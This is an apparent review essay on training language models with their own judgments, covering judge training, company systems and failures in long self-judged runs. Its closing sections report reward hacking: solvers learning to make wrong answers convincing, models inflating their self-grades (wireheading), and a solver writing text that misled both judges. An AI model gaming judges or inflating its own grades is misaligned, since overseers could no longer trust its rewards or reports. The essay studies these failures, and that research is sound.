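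The comparison is less impressive because solver training worked poorly. The table has no column for the untrained models, but two of them have been tested on MATH-500 elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues measured 63.6% for the 3B model, and Liu measured about 76% for the 7B model. Chen and colleagues (2026) measured 59.6% and 70.9% after solver training, and 65.6% and 74.7% after judge training. The tests may have used different prompts and length limits, but judge training may have done little more than preserve the models' accuracy on this benchmark, while solver training lowered it.

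Alternating training did better than solver training at all three model sizes, by 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points. For the 1.5B model, about 1.9 of the 2.5 points came from three small competition tests, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Mixed training was clearly worse than alternating training for the 1.5B and 7B models. Chen and colleagues argue that the solving goal dominates when both goals share a training step.

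A further experiment suggests that training a model to judge might help it solve problems by making it better at recovering from mistakes. The researchers took partial solutions by the 7B model, had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes, and asked each version of the model to finish the solutions. The version trained to judge recovered from the mistakes much more often than the untrained version or the one trained to solve.

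Training models to solve problems improved their judging less consistently than training them to judge improved their solving. The next table shows how often each model correctly judged solutions written by a separate reasoning model.

| Model | Before training | After solver training | After judge training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

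Training on solving had almost no effect on the 1.5B model's judging and made the 3B model's worse, but it improved the 7B model's judging nearly as much as training on judging did. Chen and colleagues emphasise the asymmetry between the two kinds of training, but it largely disappears at 7B, the largest size they tested. The figures are plain accuracies, which can rise even if Youden's J doesn't.

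The third premise requires transfer in both directions, and these results support only one, using labels that a self-judging loop wouldn't have. They also show that a small model's verdicts can be of little use before judge training. Adding the untrained 1.5B model's verdicts to a majority vote over its answers barely changed accuracy on three benchmarks and lowered it from 14.3% to 10.7% on a fourth. After judge training, the verdicts raised accuracy on three of the four and didn't lower it on the other.

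### Teaching a judge to find the mistake

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, use the reference solution to get more detailed guidance for the judge than a right-or-wrong label, which doesn't show where a solution went wrong. Their starting point is that a model that can't find a flaw unaided can often find it by comparing the attempt with a correct solution.

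The method uses two copies of one model. The teacher receives the problem, an attempt and the reference solution. The student receives only the problem and the attempt, both during and after training, and writes a verdict with feedback. At each word the student writes, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at the same point. A second reward, based on the answer key, encourages correct verdicts.

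The test ran the judge in a loop with a solver, Qwen3-8B. The solver writes a solution, the judge accepts or rejects it with feedback, and the solver revises a rejected solution, for up to 20 rounds. The science questions were either "hard", meaning the solver got them right less than 20% of the time, or "hardest", meaning it never got them right in the attempts used to sort them.

| Judge | Hardest | Hard |
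|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Untrained | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Trained | 21.0% | 42.4% |

The untrained judge gave the solver essentially no benefit. It accepted flawed solutions, and its scores rose from round to round while accuracy did not improve. When the researchers replaced its verdicts with correct ones on hard maths problems, its written feedback raised accuracy by 5.2 points compared with telling the solver only that its solution seemed wrong. The untrained judge could therefore give some useful feedback, but it often failed to recognise which solutions needed it. Feedback from the trained judge added another 3.2 points.

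On the hard maths problems, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained judge and 20.6% with the untrained one, and the gap grew over the rounds. When both judges accepted the same share of solutions, those the trained judge accepted were three to five times as likely to be right. Among simpler training methods, rewarding the judge only for correct verdicts helped only a little, and training it to copy the teacher's written feedback didn't help at all. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that a judge trained on the teacher's text makes mistakes once it has to continue its own.

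In their first experiment, Wu and Raghunathan trained only the judge. In a second, they trained the solver inside the feedback loop, rewarding it when its final answer matched the answer key. They started from a solver that had stopped improving under ordinary training, and compared feedback from the trained judge with feedback the solver wrote for itself.

| Solver training | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
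|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Added training with its own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Added training with the trained judge's feedback | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The solver's first attempt improved by 7.5 points with the trained judge and by 6.1 points without it, so most of the gain came from practice at revising, with rewards based on the answer key. Training the judge added only 1.4 points when the solver worked alone, but 3.9 points after 20 rounds with the judge's help.

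### Training the judge on the solver's answers

In the experiments with the self-verification judge, the solver's reward still came from the answer key. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) describe RLLM, a method from Meta that uses the judge's scores as the reward. They conclude that the judge must train on answers from the solver it will later grade and be substantially more capable than that solver. Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues give the detailed results in *RLLM*.

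The solver is the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B. To train a judge, the researchers sample 16 of the solver's answers to each maths problem, have the much larger GPT-OSS-120B mark each one right or wrong, and reward the judge when its verdict matches that mark. They then freeze the judge and train the solver on its verdicts. In the table, judging accuracy is measured on held-out answers, where guessing should score about 50%, and solving accuracy is the average over five maths competitions.

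| Judge | Judging accuracy | Solver's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained solver) | – | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 56.6% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on its own answers | 56.9% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 70.3% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the solver's answers | 81.1% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers | – | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on Qwen3-8B's answers | – | 40.4% |

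In the second row, an instruction-tuned model judges its own solutions. The solver gained 3.6 points using verdicts from an untrained copy of itself, without an answer key. If half the held-out answers were right, the judge's 56.6% accuracy gives a Youden's J of only about 0.13, so the gain fits the theory that any positive J can help. The judge may have had an advantage over the solver because it reasoned before each verdict, while the solver trained with its long reasoning mode switched off.

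Even with labels from a far larger model, however, training raised this small judge's accuracy by only 0.3 points, and the solver did slightly worse. The 32B judge improved by almost 11 points. Whitehouse and colleagues take this as evidence that a judge needs to be more capable than the solver. It may instead show that a 1.7B model learns little about judging from right-or-wrong labels. Wu and Raghunathan trained a 4B judge for an 8B solver using more detailed guidance from reference solutions, and it worked almost as well as an 8B judge (26.4% against 27.4% on hard maths). A judge smaller than the solver can therefore still learn to help it.

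The benefit of training the 32B judge is also less certain than the average gain suggests. Across five competitions, the solver scored an average of 1.5 points higher when it was trained with the trained judge instead of the untrained one, but nearly all of that gain came from HMMT 2024, where it scored 33.3% instead of 26.7%. The average gain on the other four was 0.3 points. The solver also improved on a physics benchmark, from 16.5% to 18.8%, which is some further evidence that training the judge helps.

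Two judges trained on answers from a model other than the solver were no better for the solver than an untrained judge, and perhaps slightly worse, even though both had improved at judging the kind of answers they trained on. This is probably because models make different mistakes, so learning to spot Llama's doesn't help much with Qwen's. The solver's mistakes also change over a long training loop, so a judge trained only at the start may gradually lose its advantage.

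### Where the judge's lessons came from

Experiments that train the judge with an answer key can show that judging skill helps a solver, but not that a closed loop without an answer key produces that skill.

| Experiment | What trained the judge | What rewarded the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Assumptions about which answer is better | The judge |
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | Format only | The judge, plus format |
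| Kwan and colleagues | Nothing | The judge, plus format and search |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | Answer key | Answer key, when it trained on solving |
| Wu and Raghunathan | Reference solutions and answer key | Answer key |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | Verdicts of a larger model | The judge |

Only J-Zero and Multi-Agent Evolve trained the judge without ground truth or a stronger model in the training loop. J-Zero's labels carry information about quality, unlike Multi-Agent Evolve's format reward. However, J-Zero's Judge began as a specialised reward model that already chose the better response on 92.6% of pairs in a standard benchmark.

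J-Zero's labels also depend on the Solver improving. Suppose the Solver learned to pad its answers because the Judge scored padded answers higher. J-Zero would still label those answers as better than the Challenger's, and training on these labels would strengthen the Judge's bias toward padding. EvoLM, which trains a rubric writer alongside the solver, has a similar risk when it treats a later version's response as the better one. Such labels work while training is going well, but they can't be used to detect when it starts going badly.

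### Measuring the judge during training

Chu and colleagues checked for this problem by testing the Judge after each iteration on RM-Bench, a collection of response pairs unrelated to the loop. Its accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. Almost all of the improvement came from pairs in which the worse response has the more elaborate style, where accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. On pairs where the better response is also the more elaborate one, accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Style seems to influence the Judge less than it did before training, which is the opposite of what would happen if the Judge had learned to favor padding.

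This is better evidence than SERL's, where the judge became more consistent but nobody compared its verdicts with an outside standard. However, RM-Bench's pairs stay fixed while the Solver's answers change during training. This matters because Whitehouse and colleagues found that judges could get better at judging one model's answers without becoming more useful for judging another's.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) compares a judge's rewards with real outcomes as training goes on. One model proposes experiments, and a second model, the judge, predicts how well each would turn out, which serves as the reward. One version keeps the judge frozen, and the other periodically recalibrates it on the results of real runs.

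The frozen predictor's rewards drifted away from the real ones after step 64, and the gap reached about 2.0 by step 96. By then the proposing model had shifted towards a type of experiment that the predictor overrated, which grew from 30% to 79% of its proposals. With recalibration, the gap was 0.85 at step 96 and fell to 0.17 by step 128, after another 236 real runs. The recalibrated predictor ordered pairs of proposals correctly only 61% to 69% of the time, but that was enough to guide training.

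Those real runs are ground truth, so this supports checking a judge against real results from time to time, rather than letting it learn from its own judgments. A self-judging experiment could similarly use a hidden answer key, but only for measurement. Researchers would run one experiment with a frozen judge and another with a judge that learns from peer consensus, and measure each judge's J on the solver's current answers every few dozen steps. None of these experiments reports that comparison for an instruction-tuned model judging its own answers.

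## Self-judgment in large-scale training by AI companies

AI companies have also trained models on the models' own judgments, at a scale that few academic groups can match. Their technical reports usually describe one long training process and give scores for the finished model. Without a comparison run that leaves out self-judging, readers can't tell from those scores how much it contributed. A company probably wouldn't keep an expensive component that did nothing, so its use is weak evidence that self-judging helps, but companies also rarely publish failed attempts.

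### Teaching a judge to mark proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They trained a DeepSeek model to write mathematical proofs and to judge them. Answer keys are of limited use for this task, because wrong reasoning can lead to a right final answer and many problems require only a proof.

Models that had not been trained to judge proofs did it poorly. Models trained on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws. When the solver had to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where a separately trained judge easily found mistakes. This counts against the first premise of self-judging, at least for a task this hard.

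The researchers therefore trained the judge first. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof scored 0. The judge writes an analysis and then its own score s′, and earns

judge reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

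where s is the mathematicians' score, and format is 1 if the analysis follows the required layout and 0 otherwise.

Under this reward, a judge that correctly gives a flawed proof 0 earns full reward even if it invented the flaw it describes. To prevent this, the researchers had mathematicians also score a set of the judge's analyses, trained a meta-judge to predict those scores, and multiplied the judge's reward by the meta-judge's score. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the judge's scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-judge also produced these quality figures, so part of the rise may reflect the judge learning what the meta-judge scores highly. The meta-judge did at least start from expert ratings, unlike the one Wu and colleagues used, which came to favour high scores.

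### Paying the solver to admit its mistakes

The solver starts as a copy of the trained judge. It writes a proof, then an assessment of that proof ending in a score s′. GRPO trains it with the reward

solver reward = format × [ 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m ]

Here s is the judge's score for the proof, and m is the judge's rating of the solver's self-assessment. If m is 1, the reward works out as follows:

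| Judge's score for the proof | Solver's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A solver that fails receives some reward if it reports the failure and none if it claims success. But s now comes from the judge rather than a mathematician, so if the solver reports a flaw that the judge has missed, this reduces its reward by 0.24. The solver's prompt includes the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!", which is true only of mistakes that the judge can find.

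After each round, the researchers combined the judging and solving skills in one model and trained the next judge from it. The judge and the solver are therefore successive versions of the same model.

### Labelling new proofs without mathematicians

As the solver improved, its errors became subtler, and the judge needed fresh examples of them. Mathematicians took longer and longer to label these, so Shao and colleagues automated the work:

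1. The judge writes several independent analyses of each new proof.
2. For every analysis that reports a flaw, the model checks several times whether the flaw is real. The analysis counts only if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof receives that score. If no reported flaw survives, the proof receives a 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to mathematicians.

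This procedure can catch flaws that a majority vote would miss. Suppose each analysis has a 20% chance of noticing a real flaw. A majority vote of 16 analyses would almost always pass the proof, but at least one of the 16 would notice the flaw 97% of the time, if their errors are independent. Repetition also makes false alarms more likely. If each analysis has a 10% chance of inventing a flaw in a correct proof, 16 analyses will produce at least one invented flaw 81% of the time. The second step is meant to remove false alarms, and it relies on checking a reported flaw being easier than finding one.

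In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. The researchers report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they give no figures. The main danger is a flaw that the judge can't recognise however many times it reads the proof. The procedure labels such a proof 1, and the next judge learns to accept it.

### What the competition results show

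For each of the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and judged each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones using the criticisms, for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
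| Putnam 2024 (undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level, and the Putnam score of 118 out of 120 exceeds the best human score of 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified real flaws in its own work. Because people graded the proofs, these results are strong evidence that a trained model can judge its own proofs, although they cover only 24 problems.

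DeepSeek's model scored higher than models from OpenAI and Google in every category on a set of 91 somewhat easier problems. This comparison is less convincing because DeepSeek's own final judge graded the solutions, and DeepSeek's model had been trained to score well with that judge or a closely related one.

Shao and colleagues also describe a cycle in which the judge and the solver improve each other. They don't report a run with a judge trained only on the original expert scores, so the size of the cycle's effect is unknown.

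### Ranking answers against rubrics

*Kimi K2* (2025), a report on a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes training the model on its own judgments of its creative writing and answers to open-ended questions. In the same stage of training, the rewards for mathematics, coding and similar tasks came from programs and, in some cases, other trained judges.

Moonshot didn't assume that ordinary instruction tuning would produce a good judge. During fine-tuning, it trained K2 on a mixture of public and in-house preference data to give it a basic ability to judge. In reinforcement learning, K2 then writes several responses to a request and compares them in pairs, using three kinds of rubric:

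- Core rubrics describe the company's general standards, such as clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone.
- Prescriptive rubrics forbid particular tricks. A response may not open by praising the question, for example, or explain why it is a good response.
- Rubrics written by Moonshot's data team cover specific kinds of request.

The ban on self-praise suggests that solvers had already found ways to flatter the judge, or that Moonshot expected them to.

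During reinforcement learning, K2 also answers tasks that have checkable results, and these answers, with their known results, continually update the judge. This should help it keep up as the solver changes. Whitehouse and colleagues found that a judge needs practice on answers from the solver it will grade, and K2's judge gets this practice, but only on checkable tasks. Learning which mathematical solutions are right might make a judge less likely to favor essays that are confident but wrong, but it seems unlikely to teach the judge which of two poems is better. *Kimi K2* asserts that the skill carries over to tasks without checkable results, but doesn't measure whether it does.

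The training rule may also make K2 less sensitive to noise in the judge. For each response it aims at

log( new probability ÷ old probability ) = (reward − group mean) ÷ τ

where τ is a constant that controls the size of the change. Unlike GRPO, this rule doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so tiny differences in reward change the model very little. The benefit depends on how Moonshot turned rankings into rewards, which the report leaves unclear. A ranking alone doesn't reveal whether the best response won narrowly.

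K2 did particularly well at writing. In a test judged by a language model, it won 85.0% of its creative writing comparisons, while Claude Opus 4 won 68.5% and DeepSeek-V3 won 59.3%. On the same test's hard prompts, K2 scored 54.5%, behind Claude Opus 4 at 59.7%. In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on the LMSYS Arena, a public site where people compare anonymous responses, based on more than 3,000 votes. These results are consistent with self-judging having worked, but the preference data and the rest of the fine-tuning could also explain them.

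The report acknowledges that K2 may sound more certain than it should, because the rubrics penalise hedging and reward single, decisive answers. Training on checkable tasks is unlikely to correct this, because a program that compares final answers doesn't measure how confident the model sounded.

### A solver that is its own reward model

DeepSeek used separate reward models only briefly in training DeepSeek-R1, to limit reward hacking. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping them for tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the model in training judges its own responses against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. DeepSeek used what it calls "a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

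Of the company systems described here, DeepSeek's V4 system is the closest to the academic experiments in which one model is both solver and co-trained judge. The larger of the two V4 models has 1.6 trillion parameters, so the approach is at least compatible with training a very large and capable model. DeepSeek's report describes the scoring as robust but includes no measurements of the judge. It also omits the number of annotations, the reward used to train the judging, and how DeepSeek avoided the reward hacking that had limited the older method.

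The last stage of DeepSeek's training may have helped prevent the model from exploiting a judge. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models, each on its own domain. The final model then learned to match the specialists' word probabilities on text it had written itself. This replaced a final round of reinforcement learning, so the final model had no judge to exploit at that point. It could still pick up any tricks the specialists had learned from their judges.

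### Labels chosen because they fit together

Researchers at Anthropic tried to do without human labels altogether, and without instruction tuning. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start from a base model and a set of unlabelled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for the true-or-false labels with the highest score:

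score = α · [ sum over all claims of log P(label | claim, all other labels) ] − number of contradictions

The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels follow a single concept that the model already has. The constant α weights this term. The second term penalises contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. Without the second term, the search can give every claim the same label, which is very easy to predict, and on preference data it almost always did.

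The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim, has the model predict its label from the existing labels, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. It occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search continues.

The researchers then trained Llama models on the finished labels. The table compares their accuracy on new examples with that of the same models trained on other labels.

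| Task | Answer key or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution right? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which response is better? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

Only the Alpaca row compares ICM with ordinary human labels, which came from one person per example. People were right only 60% of the time on the blog posts, so ICM seems to have drawn out an ability that the model would have learned poorly from human labels.

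In the paper's first version, Wen and colleagues used ICM to train a chat assistant. The method labelled about 6,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's production data. A first reward model, trained on those labels, labelled the rest of the nearly 400,000 pairs, and the researchers trained a final reward model on the resulting data. The final model picked the better response 75.0% of the time on RewardBench, against 72.2% for a reward model trained on human labels. They then used each of these two reward models to train an assistant from the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of comparisons with the other one, as scored by the reward model used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

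Both assistants were far weaker than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much longer training and won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant. In a revised version of the paper, Wen and colleagues replaced this experiment with a longer one on Claude 4 Sonnet, in which the two kinds of assistant did equally well on average. The label-free assistant was better at chat and safety but worse at maths and coding, where the researchers suspect the human labels were more accurate.

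### Where consistency isn't enough

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make their method, ICM, fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, without giving the model this rule. ICM did no better than guessing, because consistency can't reveal a preference that only the researchers knew.

The successes may also owe less to ICM than they first appear to, because the model apparently needed little more on these benchmarks than to see what the task was. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. That alone recovered 53% to 93% of the accuracy gap between a bare prompt and a prompt full of correct examples. A simple method that fed the model's predictions back as examples and removed contradictions recovered 83% to 100%.

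Their other findings weaken the evidence further:

- With about 30,000 training examples instead of about 2,000, correct labels gave roughly 10 more points of accuracy. The simple label-free methods mostly gained nothing, or collapsed to near chance.
- On TruthfulQA, the contradiction rule grouped answers according to the answer key, so the 90.9% result wasn't truly label-free.
- When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy reached about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the method had labelled all 256 examples.

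Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested the simple method and several others on harder data. When used to identify true political statements, most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. On questions of political values, which have no correct answer, the simple method marked every liberal answer correct. The researchers didn't test ICM, but it also looks for labels that fit together, and labels based on political leaning fit together very well. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed where these methods matter most, on tasks without an answer key.

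### How much outside grounding each system kept

| System | What grounded the judge | Outside checks as training continued |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Experts' scores for proofs and for criticisms | Expert labels at first, later only quality checks |
| *Kimi K2* | Preference data and written rubrics | Results of checkable tasks, throughout |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Rubrics and a small set of human annotations | None described for these tasks |
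| Wen and colleagues | A one-line criterion and rules against contradictions | None described for the reward model |

Unlike CoNL, none of these systems relied on instruction tuning alone to produce a usable judge. Moonshot and the DeepSeekMath-V2 team first trained their judges on human ratings, DeepSeek-V4's training used at least some human ratings, and Anthropic's method began with a base model. People still decided what counted as good in every case. Even in the experiment without human labels, Anthropic supplied the criterion, the requests and the reward model that scored the finished assistants.

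DeepSeekMath-V2 and K2, the two best-documented systems, also ground their judges in different ways. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses expert scores on the same task that the model judges, but these stop before training ends. K2's outside checks continue throughout training, but they cover different tasks from the ones where the model's own opinion sets the reward. In either system, the judge could drift without this being visible in the outside data. Detecting the drift would take human ratings on the self-judged task, collected throughout training.

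## What happens when self-judged training runs long

In several experiments with a hidden answer key, reward and accuracy rose together at first and then separated.

### The majority answer as a reward

Majority-answer training, one of CoNL's baselines, needs no judge. An attempt at a problem gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the majority answer across attempts, and 0 otherwise. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes using this reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, with 32 attempts per problem. The researchers repeated the training, rewarding matches with the true answer instead, and tested both trained models on competition problems outside the training data.

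On two of the three training sets, the majority reward worked about as well as true answers and roughly doubled the starting accuracy. On the third set, DAPO, which contains 17,398 harder problems, accuracy kept pace with true-answer training at first. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the level that true-answer training eventually reached, and then collapsed. By step 1,200 the model answered every problem with "1" surrounded by incoherent text.

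The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed, because identical answers always match the majority. Anyone watching only the reward would have thought the model was improving sharply. The model's divergence from its starting version, which can be measured without an answer key, also jumped. But it jumped during the collapse, not before, so researchers could use it to decide when to return to an earlier version but not to predict the collapse.

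He et al. found the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of attempts, and nearly every setting eventually failed. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps. Rewards based on the model's confidence failed in other ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token produced repetition.

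### One question with a wrong majority

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, but the model answers 15 in 60% of its attempts and 12 in the rest. With three attempts, 15 wins the majority vote if it appears at least twice, which happens with probability 0.6³ + 3 · 0.6² · 0.4, or about 65%. If the attempts end in 15, 15 and 12, GRPO gives each wrong answer an advantage of +0.71 and the right one −1.41. Votes that 12 wins move the model towards 12, but they happen less often. On average, the model becomes more likely to answer 15, which makes 15 more likely to win the next vote.

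| Attempts ending in 15 | Accuracy | Votes won by 15 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 65% | 0.76 |
| 80% | 20% | 90% | 0.84 |
| 95% | 5% | 99% | 0.95 |

The reward would have followed the same path if 15 had been the right answer, so it doesn't show whether 15 is right. More attempts per vote make the problem worse in this case, because 15 wins about 87% of votes from the start when each vote uses 32 attempts.

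He et al. saw something similar on real problems when they used a confidence reward. They trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, and in 22 cases training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred, right or wrong.

### Why every problem gets the same answer

Sharpening doesn't fully explain the collapse, because on its own it would leave accuracy equal to the share of problems whose most common answer was right. He et al. also found that runs on 128 or fewer training problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while runs on 512 or more collapsed.

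Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on what the problems share. In a simplified model, every problem has two possible answers, and the log-odds of the first answer to problem i are

z_i = u_i + λv

Here u_i belongs to that problem alone, v is a tendency that affects all problems, such as a general preference for answering "1", and λ is the strength of its effect. With N problems and three attempts per vote, training changes the log-odds at the rate

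dz_i/dt = (η/N) · F(z_i) + ηλ² · (average of F over all problems)

where η is the learning rate, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), and p is the probability of the first answer. The first term pushes each problem towards its own majority answer. It shrinks as N grows, because each problem comes up less often. The second term doesn't shrink, because every problem contributes to the shared tendency. While the model is still unsure, a small chance imbalance towards one answer pulls all the problems that way, and the imbalance grows. Once one answer to a problem has a probability above about 79%, that problem resists the pull.

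In Ding's simulations, collapse begins when N exceeds roughly 2.6 ÷ (λ² · ln[0.096/F]), where F is measured at the start of training. If λ is 0.1 and the model initially gives its preferred answers a 60% probability, the limit is about 370 problems. At 75%, it is about 10,000. Real values of λ are unknown, so the resemblance to He and colleagues' threshold may be a coincidence. The mechanism has some experimental support. In a very small language model, removing the shared tendency prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. But the theory couldn't predict which runs of that model would fail any better than a rule that always predicted failure.

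The theory suggests that a more confident starting model should train longer before it collapses, and the results from He et al. fit this. A 1.5B Qwen model already trained on worked reasoning kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout, while a base model of the same size had almost none correct by step 200. In the Llama family, the base model collapsed by step 40 and the fine-tuned model collapsed later. Instruction tuning therefore seems to delay collapse but not reliably prevent it.

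### Wrong answers that the judge accepts

A vote only counts matching answers, but a judge reads the solution, so the solver can learn what makes the judge accept it. Zhou (2026) tested this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, using the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B as both solver and judge. The model wrote four answers to each school maths problem, accepted or rejected each one, and was trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. Zhou stopped the solver from reasoning at length before answering so that it would make more errors.

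Over two rounds, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%, and its J fell from 0.31 to 0.06. Training rewards the acceptance rate, so without the hidden answer key the run would have looked like a large success.

The flat accuracy is weak evidence against the judge, because the same training with true answers raised accuracy by only 3 points. The growing acceptance of wrong answers is stronger evidence, since training with true answers didn't cause it. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the new wrong answers, so the solver hadn't just learned one judge's quirks. The failure isn't inevitable, since it appeared in only three of five runs with Gemma-3-12B as both solver and judge.

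Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, ran a similar loop for much longer. The judge read each solution and answered a general question such as "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log probability it assigned to "Yes". Qwen3-4B-Base played both roles, so the judge changed along with the solver. Accuracy on school maths rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as high as in a run that used the true answers.

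When training continued well past that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, which would have been clear from reading a few of them. They contained stock phrases presenting the answer as the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer many times. Rentschler and Roberts compare this to acquiescence bias, the tendency of people in surveys to agree with whatever a question suggests.

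### When the model writes its own reward

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave models a more direct way to cheat. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of the reward instead of doing the task. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds under three conditions:

- Control: the model answers, and an outside score sets the reward.
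- Honest: the model also grades its own answer, but the outside score still sets the reward.
- Selfgrade: the model's grade, between 0 and 1, is the reward.

In the Selfgrade condition, if honest grades average r, giving a grade of 1 earns 1 − r more on average, regardless of the answer's quality. Africa and Ting prove that this shortcut beats any honest strategy whenever it is always available and honest work can't earn the maximum.

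The tasks were single-digit arithmetic, deciding whether a film review is positive, and summarising a news story in one sentence. Grade inflation is the average grade minus the average outside score. On summaries, inflation reached about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. On film reviews, it was about 0.20 when grades set the reward. In the Honest condition, inflation on film reviews and arithmetic was close to zero or negative.

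The 0.55 probably overstates the models' overconfidence, because the outside score for summaries measures word overlap with a reference summary, and even a good summary usually scores far below 1. The difference of 0.37 between the two conditions is better evidence of the incentive's effect. Llama's outside score on summaries also ended at about 0.05 in the Selfgrade condition, versus 0.20 in the Control condition, so the model had largely stopped doing the task. Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. In the worst case, the reward approached its maximum while the outside score stayed near zero, so someone looking only at the reward would again have thought the training had succeeded.

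This setup makes cheating unusually easy, because training directly reinforces the text of a high grade. Most of the loops described so far reward the judge for something else, such as consistency, or don't train its verdicts at all. One of the authors was asked whether two models grading each other would also inflate their grades, and replied that they probably would, with the signal passing through the other model and back. The author added that showing this would probably take harder tasks, because the grades might otherwise reach the maximum too quickly. These answers are guesses. Rankings leave less room for inflation than grades do, since four answers can't all come first.

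### Failures that a second judge misses

Without an answer key, researchers often check progress with a stronger judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how this can fail. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores, used those judges to supply the rewards for three instruction-tuned solvers, and then scored the results with the reference judge.

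When the small judges scored solutions without reasoning first, the rewards rose almost to the maximum, but the reference judge's scores eventually fell, which was a useful warning in this case. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the reference judge's scores kept rising too. The researchers found out why only by reading the Llama solver's outputs. The solver had largely stopped doing what users asked and had learned to write text that misled judges about the quality of its response. They found this pattern consistently in 100 outputs. The same solver won about 90% of its creative writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4.1. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to target the trick didn't stop it. Reasoning judges provided a more demanding reward, but the failure didn't show up in that reward or in a larger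 model's verdict.

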